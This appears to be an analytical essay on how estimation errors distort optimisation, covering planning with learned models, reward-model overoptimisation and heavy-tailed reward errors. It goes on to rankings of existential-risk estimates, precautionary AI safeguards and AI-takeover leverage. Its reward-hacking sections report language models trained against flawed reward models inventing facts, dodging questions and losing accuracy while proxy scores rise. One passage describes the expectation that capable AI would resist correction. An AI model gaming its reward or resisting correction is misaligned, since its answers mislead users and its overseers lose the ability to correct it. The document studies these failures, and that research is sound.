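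An error of ε in the reward can recur at every step, which gives the first factor of 1/(1 − γ). A wrong next state can do more harm because it may change all later rewards, which are together worth up to 1/(1 − γ). This error can also recur at every step, so the factor appears twice.

At a discount of 0.99, the two factors are 100 and 10,000. If the predicted rewards are off by 0.01, the value is off by at most 1, out of a possible 100. If the next states are wrong with probability 0.01, the limit on the value error is 99, which is almost useless to the planner. To bring the limit down to 1, that probability would have to fall to about 0.0001.

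This is a worst case, but large errors do occur. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down for good. If the model omits this risk, the estimated value of the robot's policy is 100, but the true value is about 50. This error causes disappointment but no regret if the robot is equally likely to break down whatever it does. If some policies are safer than others, the planner may also choose the wrong one. As in any ranking, regret is at most twice the largest error in estimated value.

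### Why a shorter horizon can give a better plan

Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that a planner with a poor model can do better by looking less far ahead than would be best with a perfect model. Suppose a delivery robot can do a nearby job worth 10 now, or follow a 30-step route to a job worth 20. The route is safe in the robot's model, but the robot actually has a 5% chance of getting permanently stuck at each step. The intended discount factor for later rewards is 0.99 per step.

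| Discount used for planning | Value of the route in the model | Choice | True value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 14.8 | Route | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 4.3 | Nearby job | 10 |

The lower discount helps because it reduces distant rewards much as the missing risk does. A discount of 0.94 (0.99 × 0.95) would give the route its true value.

Jiang and colleagues' explanation also covers models that are merely noisy. At a discount factor of zero, only the immediate reward counts, so errors about what happens next can't affect the plan. As the discount factor rises, more policies could be the best under some model, and the planner has more chances to choose one that looks good because of noise. Similarly, an investor with more assets has more ways to fit the noise in past returns.

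Their limit on regret has one part for the later rewards that the planner ignores and another for model errors. A longer horizon reduces the first and increases the second, so the best horizon grows as the model improves. A shorter horizon loses reward when the model is right. If the route were safe, the robot that planned with a discount factor of 0.95 would give up 4.8 in reward.

### Search failures and scoring failures

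When a planner fails, engineers usually either let it search longer or try to improve its model. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell which response suits a given failure. They studied simulated robots that plan with a *visual world model*, a neural network that predicts how the robot's actions will change a compressed version of the camera image.

The planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted outcome is close to it. In its standard form, the planner tries 300 random sequences of actions, keeps the ten whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, and draws new sequences around those. It repeats this for 30 rounds, for a total of 9,000 candidates.

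In a *search failure*, a working plan would have had the lowest predicted cost, but the planner never tried it. In a *scoring failure*, the planner tried a bad plan whose predicted cost was no higher than that of a working plan. To tell these apart, Jia and colleagues took most of their tasks from recorded demonstrations and used the final image of each recording as the goal, so the demonstrator's actions were a known solution. They calculated the cost of that solution with the planner's own model and compared it with the costs of the candidates the planner had tried.

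| Environment | World model | Failed plans | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block into place) | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall (reaching a goal through a door) | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld (robot-arm tasks such as opening a door) | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |

JEPA-WM also had no search failures on Metaworld, and two models trained on data from real robots had none in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen.

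On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues found that the cost worked well when computed from images of the real outcomes but poorly with the model's predictions. They measured how often a successful plan had a lower cost than a failed one, where 0.5 is chance. The cost scored 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predictions. Among plans for the same task, it ranked 98% of pairs correctly on real outcomes but only 25% on predictions.

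The known solutions had a real cost of 0 and a predicted cost of 0.58, while the planner's choices had a predicted cost of 0.32. In all 68 tasks where the candidate with the lowest predicted cost failed, its real cost was higher than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3.

Jia and colleagues explain the pattern by treating each predicted cost as the real cost plus an error. Shared errors drop out as usual. If the option-specific errors are independent, average zero and have a spread of σ, the expected regret from choosing among N fixed candidates is at most

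2σ√(2 log N)

For 9,000 candidates, the formula gives 8.5σ. When σ is small compared with the differences between good and bad plans, the planner will choose a good plan if it has tried one, so most failures happen because the search didn't find one. When σ is large, the plan with the lowest estimated cost is usually the one whose cost was most underestimated. The formula is only a guide to real planners, because earlier errors partly determine which candidates they try next.

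This predicts that a longer search should help on PushT but not on Metaworld. Jia and colleagues made the search four times larger:

| | PushT, DINO-WM | PushT, JEPA-WM | Metaworld, DINO-WM | Metaworld, JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 96 | 96 | 112 | 112 |
| Solved with the standard search | 62 | 68 | 45 | 27 |
| Solved with four times the search | 70 | 70 | 43 | 34 |

On Metaworld with DINO-WM, the larger search found a plan with a lower predicted cost for 108 of the 112 tasks, but solved two fewer tasks than the smaller search. With JEPA-WM, the number of tasks solved rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. On PushT, the predicted and real costs tended to fall together, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.24 between their changes. On Metaworld, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.02.

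### Averaging demonstrations instead of choosing among them

If the model can't rank plans, it may be better not to use it. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues found the 30 recorded demonstrations whose start and end best matched the robot's current position and its goal. At least one of the 30 would have worked in 95% of the tasks. Choosing one at random solved 45%, and letting the model choose solved 50% or 52%, depending on the model. Averaging the 30 sequences of actions and carrying out the result, without the model, solved 76%.

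Averaging works because the demonstrations deviate from an ideal plan in different directions, so their deviations partly cancel. Averaging K demonstrations reduces the part of the cost due to these deviations to 1/K of its size, but it does not remove any mistake that the demonstrations share.

The method also relied heavily on information about where the robot's hand should end up, and solved only 13 of the 168 tasks without it. Most of its advantage over a search that started from demonstrations came from placing the hand correctly. But it beat the model's choice even when Jia and colleagues counted only whether the object ended up in the right place. By that measure, it solved 33 or 34 tasks that the model's choice did not, and failed three that the model's choice solved.

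Averaging the demonstrations worked poorly where the robot had to follow a precise path. On Wall, it solved 3 of 64 tasks because the demonstrators had gone through the door at different times. Starting the search from the demonstrations solved 59.

Since the environments differ in many ways, Jia and colleagues also varied the model's quality within PushT by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The table shows the results for DINO-WM. The shares come from 32 development tasks and the successes from 96 new ones.

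| Precision | Scoring failures, as a share of failures | Solved by searching from demonstrations | Solved by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 86 | 53 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 | 53 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 | 53 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 6 | 53 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 | 53 |

Jia and colleagues fixed a rule in advance that used the diagnosis to choose between the two methods. The rule solved 678 of 960 tasks across both models and all precisions, while always averaging solved 530. But comparing the two methods on a few trial tasks led to the same choices, so the diagnosis is mainly useful for explaining why a method fails. It also requires a known solution, and they tested it only on short simulated tasks.

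### Optimising against a reward model

Developers of language models also optimise against a learned estimate. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences by giving each answer a score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A simpler method, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

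*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised language models to score well on the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

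They used the *KL divergence* to measure how far a language model had moved from its starting point. The divergence is zero if both versions give the same answers with the same probabilities, and it grows as the new version produces answers that the old one would rarely give. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

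best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the score would peak when picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after trying up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

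Larger reward models and more data gave better results. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made little difference to when the gold score peaked. Penalizing the language model for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't improve the trade-off. These experiments used older models from the GPT-3 series.

Noise in the reward model can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normal. When the score rises by 1, expected quality rises by

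variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

This fraction is always positive, so answers with higher scores are still better on average, though by less than the difference in scores. This kind of noise causes disappointment but is no reason to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra length has stopped helping.

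### Heavy-tailed errors

Noise can do more harm if extreme errors are common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, with *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proved that when errors in the reward score are heavy-tailed, a language model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, while its answers get no better. For example, if errors exceed a large number t with probability 1/t³, errors above 1,000 occur in one answer in a billion. If training makes such answers occur once in a thousand, the average score rises by at least 1, but the KL divergence is only 0.013. With normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 1 requires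 a KL divergence of at least 0.5. A penalty on KL divergence therefore gives little protection against rare, enormous errors.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimisation doesn't improve true quality, since independent errors can't make answers worse than average.

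Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. If a model gave the highest-scoring text they found for 1% of its answers, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a high KL divergence of 13. They couldn't search all possible texts, so rarer errors may exist.

Kwa and colleagues think the gold score could fall in the earlier experiments, even with light-tailed errors, because the errors depended on the quality of the answer. They give an example in which a score is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for ordinary ones. The highest scores then go mostly to ordinary answers, even though the score is unbiased at every level of quality. For the same reason, a planner can rank proposals in the wrong order if it scores some with a careful method and others with a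 crude one.

### What later experiments found

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a rise and then a fall in true reward as inevitable with best-of-n and similar methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this analysis depends on stated conditions and also allows true reward to improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover.

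The rise and fall has appeared in several recent experiments. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found it in best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it in models trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In one test, on medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31% after about 240 training steps. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the proxy score had reached 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

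*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in small language models trained with a KL penalty. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off, and between 41% and 66% of the gain in the proxy score did not appear in the gold score. This is mostly disappointment, since the gold score did not fall much, though further training was wasted. The gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak under a looser penalty and by at most 0.007 under two tighter ones.

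Wang and colleagues also found that the training reinforced behaviours that each reward model wrongly favoured. One gave higher scores to confident details, and the models trained on it invented facts about non-existent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Another gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up, and the models trained on it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Neither reward model penalised agreeing with a user's wrong answer, but this behaviour hardly changed because neither gave it much extra credit.

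*Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, found that a model can lose accuracy during training while staying close to the original model. Between training steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy score rose. The KL divergence from the original model was only about 0.007 at step 45. By the end of training, the answers contained more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy on a larger test set had dropped by 43 percentage points.

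Developers can retrain the reward model on new answers during training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the divergence, but each round helps less than the one before. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update brought a reward model that predicted only numerical scores back into line with expert ratings, but the language model over-optimised against it again within 200 training steps.

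The survey also describes reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring an answer. These models consistently do better on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses when a language model trains against them. As with estimated row counts in databases, an estimate's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to its performance once something optimises against it.

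### Does estimation error call for a limit on optimisation?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that general-purpose AI needs a "principled limit" on optimisation. They start from the fact that a trained model never fully achieves its training objective, because it can't represent every possible solution, learns from finite data, and stops training before it finds the best solution available. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want.

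Maier and colleagues draw on mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about the gap between the proxy and the true goal. Optimising the proxy remains useful if extreme values of the gap are rare compared with extreme values of the goal, but further optimisation does harm if extreme gaps are common enough. Developers can't write down the true goal, so they can't tell beforehand which case applies or where the harm begins. Maier and colleagues consider harm a plausible default, because the proxy leaves out many aspects of the goal and the gap can grow in any of them. They propose stopping training early or limiting model size.

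The first step of this argument is sound, but it supports less than they conclude. Every estimate in the examples so far contained errors, but many of them did not change the choice. The mathematical results do concern harmful choices, but Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions. Evidence from Kwa and colleagues also suggests that, for present reward models, the shape of the tails matters less than whether the errors depend on quality.

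A better reason to expect harm is that a proxy leaves things out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and maximising a proxy reduces everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level. Suppose we value the sum of happiness and beauty, and can have any amounts x of happiness and y of beauty for which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Maximising happiness alone gives us about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If we start with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but if we start with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25.

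Whether maximising a proxy does harm depends on the starting point. Neth shows that maximising the proxy will eventually leave us worse off if the present state contains something the proxy omits, and losing all of it would leave us worse off than we are now, whatever else we gained. He finds this condition plausible, but his result concerns the long run, so we can't infer from it how soon the harm begins.

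The proposed limit has the same difficulty, because nobody can tell whether it is strict enough without knowing where harm begins. Moving away from the original model did little harm in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but accuracy in the legal experiment fell after a tiny change, so one limit on KL divergence wouldn't suit both. Restricting the size of the language model may not help either, since Gao and colleagues found that the smaller of their two models went wrong at about the same point as the larger one. A limit that is too strict also prevents real improvements.

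If someone can check true quality, even on a sample, developers can use those checks to find the turning point. Neth suggests optimising a proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping and looking for a better proxy. For this to work, people must notice the decline in time and be able to switch the system off. Maier and colleagues' case is strongest where these conditions fail. They expect capable AI systems to resist correction, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and they fear that the resulting loss of control would be irreversible. But that expectation doesn't follow from estimation error, so it needs separate evidence.

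## Estimated probabilities of catastrophe as a guide to priorities

People who fear that AI could escape human control often state the danger as a probability, and funders and governments compare such probabilities when deciding which threats to work on first. These probabilities are harder to check than estimates of returns or running times. An investor eventually finds out whether her forecast of volatility was roughly right, but human extinction has never happened, and no one would survive it to check the forecast.

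### How people arrive at the numbers

Researchers can estimate the risk of a catastrophe by extending the trend in records of smaller disasters. The pseudonymous blogger titotal tries this in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, using a list of over 13,000 terrorist attacks. The death tolls follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending the law to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. The blogger advises against taking this figure seriously, because the data cover three factors of ten in the death toll and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend bends slightly downwards, the estimate falls by a factor of 1,000 or more.

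Other estimates multiply the probabilities of several steps. An asteroid kills everyone only if it is on course for Earth, nobody deflects it and nobody survives the impact. The errors multiply too, so if six factors are each typically off by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 15. The steps may also be related. Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the 2016 Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, but a candidate who survives the early stages probably has a better than 50% chance in the later ones.

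Every such estimate also relies on judgement, which can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. It then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one commenter expected a smaller effect among experts, and another replied that even a thousandfold shift would matter a great deal.

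### How far experts differ

In the same research, the median specialist put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on short-term questions) put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Estimates can differ far more within a group. AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within a few years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The participants debated each other and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

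More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which is a much lower bar than extinction. These are the median expert's answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
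| Slow (AI remains a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some of the disagreement about AI risk is therefore about how fast AI will improve. The speed of progress also affects priorities, because the median expert attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow.

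### When the argument is more likely to fail than the world is to end

Some official estimates are tiny, and it is tempting to conclude that the danger is safely below any reasonable limit. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this doesn't follow. A report that puts a risk at one in a billion has calculated the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

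P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The answer is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report's figure were one in a trillion, the answer would hardly change.

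Assuming that one argument in a thousand is flawed is not pessimistic, given that Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Before the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, physicists who understood the theory left one reaction out of their model and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15.

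Their main case is particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One analysis for the RHIC collider in New York put the risk from a hypothetical substance called strange matter below 2 in a billion per year. It took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. It treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw didn't reveal a larger risk in this case.

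The formula's weak point is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, which nobody knows how to estimate. If it is one in a million in the worked example instead of one in a thousand, the total is only 2 in a billion. The formula therefore shows that the report's figure is unreliable but doesn't give a reliable replacement. Ord and colleagues accept that the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is the hardest number to estimate, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the experiment. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and its safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a figure.

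Refining the original calculation helps little, but adding a second, independent argument helps a lot. If each of two arguments has a one in a thousand chance of failing, both fail only one time in a million. The safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider has this structure. It argues that any black holes would evaporate, that if they didn't, they would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that stable neutral ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Even so, no set of arguments can support a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, gave that figure in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

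Critics worry that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the one-in-a-billion estimate should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million.

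### A simulation of ranking threats

Doubt raises an estimate of one in a billion because almost any alternative is higher. It should likewise lower an unusually high estimate, since most alternatives are lower. People who rank threats pay most attention to the highest estimates, which tend to be too high because of this selection, an effect called the optimizer's curse. titotal's *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026) uses a simulation to estimate how large the effect could be.

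An imaginary researcher examines 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law with a minimum of 1 in 10 million. The density falls with the square of the probability, so a threat is one-tenth as likely to have a probability above 1 in 10,000 as above 1 in 100,000. Each of the researcher's estimates is the true probability multiplied by a random error, which is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate by any given factor. About 68% of her estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. titotal based the size of these errors on the spread of answers in expert surveys. Estimates are capped at 100%.

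In one run, the top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top threat's probability was a factor of 60,000.

titotal then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change | Effect on the overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 10 threats instead of 100 | About 1,000 |
| 1,000 threats instead of 100 | About 1 million |
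| Typical error one order of magnitude larger or smaller | Rises or falls by a factor of about 100 |
| Power of −4 instead of −2 | Little change |
| Power of −1.5 instead of −2 | Noticeably smaller |
| Every threat underestimated by a further factor of 1,000 | Still an overestimate, by at least a factor of ten |

The last change is a shared error, so it does not affect the ranking. Several favourable assumptions together can remove the overestimate, while several unfavourable ones can raise it to a factor of a trillion.

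titotal also divided the threats into 50 "grounded" ones, with typical errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 "speculative" ones, with typical errors of two. The true probabilities of both kinds came from the same power law. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was really four times as dangerous. Here the errors do cause regret, as they did for the foundation that mixed careful and crude scores. titotal notes that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, and that someone who trusts the nuclear estimate much more could still reasonably think nuclear war the greater danger.

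### What the factor of 60,000 depends on

The errors in the simulation are symmetrical when measured as factors, but that doesn't make the estimates unbiased. Suppose a risk is truly 0.1% and the researcher is equally likely to be 100 times too high or 100 times too low. Her estimate is either 10% or 0.001%, which averages about 5%, or 50 times the truth. With the errors that titotal chose, the average factor is

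exp(t²/2) ≈ 40,000

where t, the standard deviation of the error in natural logarithms, is 4.6. (Rounding impossible estimates down to 100% reduces the average, to about 7,700 for a threat at the minimum.) So the average estimate is far too high before anyone compares threats. If the researcher divided all her estimates by 40,000, they would be unbiased on average and the ranking would stay the same. The median overestimate of the top threat would then be a factor of 1.5. Nearly all her other estimates would be much too low, however, and it is hard to say which kind of error real forecasters make.

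The second important assumption is the power law. If the density of true probabilities falls as x to the power −a, the best correction for an estimate, ignoring the minimum, is

corrected log estimate = log estimate − (a − 1) × t²

With a = 2, this lowers the estimate by a factor of 1.6 billion. The correction is so large because small threats are so much more common in the model that a high estimate almost certainly belongs to a small threat with a large error. An estimate of 1% would become 6 in a trillion. But the model contains no threats below 1 in 10 million, so the corrected figure ends up just above whatever minimum the modeller chose.

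The next table shows this for a researcher whose estimate is 1%, with the same typical error throughout. The true probability is equally likely to be above or below the figure in the last column.

| Power law, a | Assumed minimum | Median true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 240 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 310,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
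| 2 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 165 million |

titotal says that the minimum doesn't affect the size of the curse, which is true of the simulation, because raising the minimum raises the true values and the estimates together. But someone who has a particular estimate and wants to know the true risk gets an answer that depends mostly on the minimum and on a. If every order of magnitude between 1 in 10 million and certainty is equally likely (a = 1), an estimate of 1% hardly needs correcting.

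No data can settle what a should be. titotal chose a power law because wars, earthquakes, floods and asteroid impacts roughly follow one, but concedes that this is not a strong argument, since those laws describe events of one type, such as small and large earthquakes, whereas the model compares different types of threat. The choice also determines much of the result. With a = 2 and the original minimum, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more is only about one in a thousand. Jack_S makes this criticism in the comments, where dan.pandori also objects that the true risks vary too little and the errors too much. titotal responded by rerunning the model with a = 1.5 and typical errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the median overestimate was still above 100.

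Another commenter, Jim Buhler, compares the problem with global health. A charity evaluator knows how effective most health programmes are, so she can be suspicious of one that looks far better. Nobody has a comparable record of threats to humanity, which makes it very hard to correct these estimates by a specific factor but doesn't make the uncorrected estimates any more reliable.

### Objections about evidence and choice

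titotal argues that an estimate can reasonably be cut by several orders of magnitude without new evidence about the threat itself, because coming top of a noisy ranking suggests that the estimate is too high, just as winning an auction suggests that the winner overbid. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, cut its estimate for deworming programmes by a factor of about eight because the estimate relied heavily on a single trial. titotal found nobody making a similar adjustment to estimates of extinction risk, which aren't based on any trials. The model's correction depends on the estimate and its reliability, not its rank, so it applies equally to someone who has only ever considered AI.

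A better objection is that different groups keep putting AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics at the top, whereas repeated runs of the model usually rank a different risk first. titotal suspects that the groups share an error, which spread from a few early writers through the closely connected communities that study these risks. Jack_S finds this implausible because researchers with different backgrounds, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and various Chinese academics, have also come to worry about AI. He adds that evidence about what AI systems can do now supports the early arguments.

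The size of the correction depends on whether people's errors are independent or shared. If five people make independent errors of the size in the simulation, averaging the logarithms of their estimates divides t² by five, and the correction falls from about nine orders of magnitude to about two. If they all inherited the same error, averaging removes none of it. The surveys can't distinguish these cases, since a shared error doesn't affect the spread of answers. Evidence that a belief passed from person to person also doesn't show that it is false.

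A researcher who hugely overestimates a threat may still have been right to work on it. MaxReith points out in the comments that the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice unless some estimates are less reliable than others, as those for speculative threats are. Jack_S argues that a speculative threat may still deserve research, because finding out whether it is real could redirect many other people's work. The case for working on a threat also depends on leverage as well as probability.

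titotal does not conclude that people should ignore these threats. A nuclear attack on one city is worth preventing even if it would never have led to extinction. His practical advice is that nobody should stake everything on a single threat when the estimates are this poor.

### When tests can't show whether an AI model is dangerous

AI developers face a narrower version of the problem. Several have defined capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. They test a model before releasing it, but the results sometimes don't show whether it has reached a threshold.

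When developers could not tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, they have often treated it as if it had. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its "ASL-3" protections, which include tighter security against theft and filters for questions about weapons of mass destruction. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Two months later OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model met its definition. OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In August 2026 it said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the classification on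 1 September.

Unnecessary safeguards cost money, delay releases and block some legitimate questions from biologists or security engineers, but the developer can relax them later. The harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards may be irreversible, especially if somebody steals the model. As with the preventive drug, safeguards are worth having when p, the probability that the model is over the threshold, is greater than C/H, where C is the cost of the safeguards and H is the harm they would be expected to prevent in a model over the threshold. If C is £10 million and H is £1 billion, the break-even probability is 1%, so a developer can be right to apply safeguards to a model that is probably safe.

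However, "we cannot rule it out" is not an estimate of p. titotal describes a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, to avoid sounding overconfident, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. A developer whose tests are weak could make the same mistake with every new model. If H is large enough, C/H is so small that almost any model would qualify. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that very high stakes justify acting on low probabilities, considers this objection and replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but this reply depends on how good those estimates are.

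The case for precaution is stronger for filters and security than for withholding a model altogether, because C is smaller. The case weakens if the developer stops testing once the safeguards are in place. If no incidents follow, the developer can't tell from that alone whether the safeguards prevented an attack or the model was never dangerous. Better tests can distinguish between these, and they also show when a model needs more protection than the precautionary level provides.

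## Estimating where work on AI risk has the most leverage

A funder needs more than an accurate estimate of the risk from AI to decide when to spend money on reducing it. Much depends on when AI becomes able to do all AI research and development without people, because progress may speed up sharply from then on. Some projects can only help if that happens late. Outreach to school pupils, for example, could matter a lot if AI reaches that point in 2045 but hardly at all if it does so in 2027. The funder therefore has to estimate both the probability of each date and the leverage her work would have given that date.

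### Weighting each scenario

To compare plans, she multiplies the two for each scenario and adds up the results:

expected effect of a plan = sum over scenarios of (probability × the plan's leverage in that scenario)

Suppose a funder can pay for a policy team that starts work now or a training programme that takes years to pay off:

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
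| Probability of the scenario | 20% | 40% | 40% | |
| Leverage of the policy team | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Leverage of the training programme | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5.0 |

The training programme looks better, but if the true probabilities are 30%, 35% and 35%, the policy team is better, by 5.1 to 4.5. Because the probabilities have to add up to 100%, overestimating the probability of one scenario means underestimating that of another, so an error in the forecast can easily change which plan looks best.

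### Preventing a takeover or improving what follows

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, in the Forethought note that separates leverage from probability, distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to make it less likely that AI systems take control from people. The other is to make the future better if they don't, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover, and V the value of the future if we avoid one, on a scale where a takeover is 0 and the best achievable future is 1. Then

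takeover impact = increase in P × V

trajectory impact = increase in V × P

People who argue about timing usually compare only how much takeover risk they could remove in each scenario. Taylor and MacAskill's main point is that V also differs between scenarios. Preventing a takeover achieves less if the future is likely to go badly anyway.

An error in the estimated takeover risk skews the estimates of takeover impact and trajectory impact in opposite directions. Suppose a year's work removes a tenth of the takeover risk. If the true risk is 10% but the planner estimates 30%, she thinks the work would remove 3 percentage points when it would remove only 1, so her estimate of takeover impact is three times the true value. She also puts P, the chance of avoiding takeover, at 70% instead of 90%, which makes her estimate of trajectory impact 22% too low. Together, these errors make her overestimate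 the ratio of takeover impact to trajectory impact by a factor of almost four.

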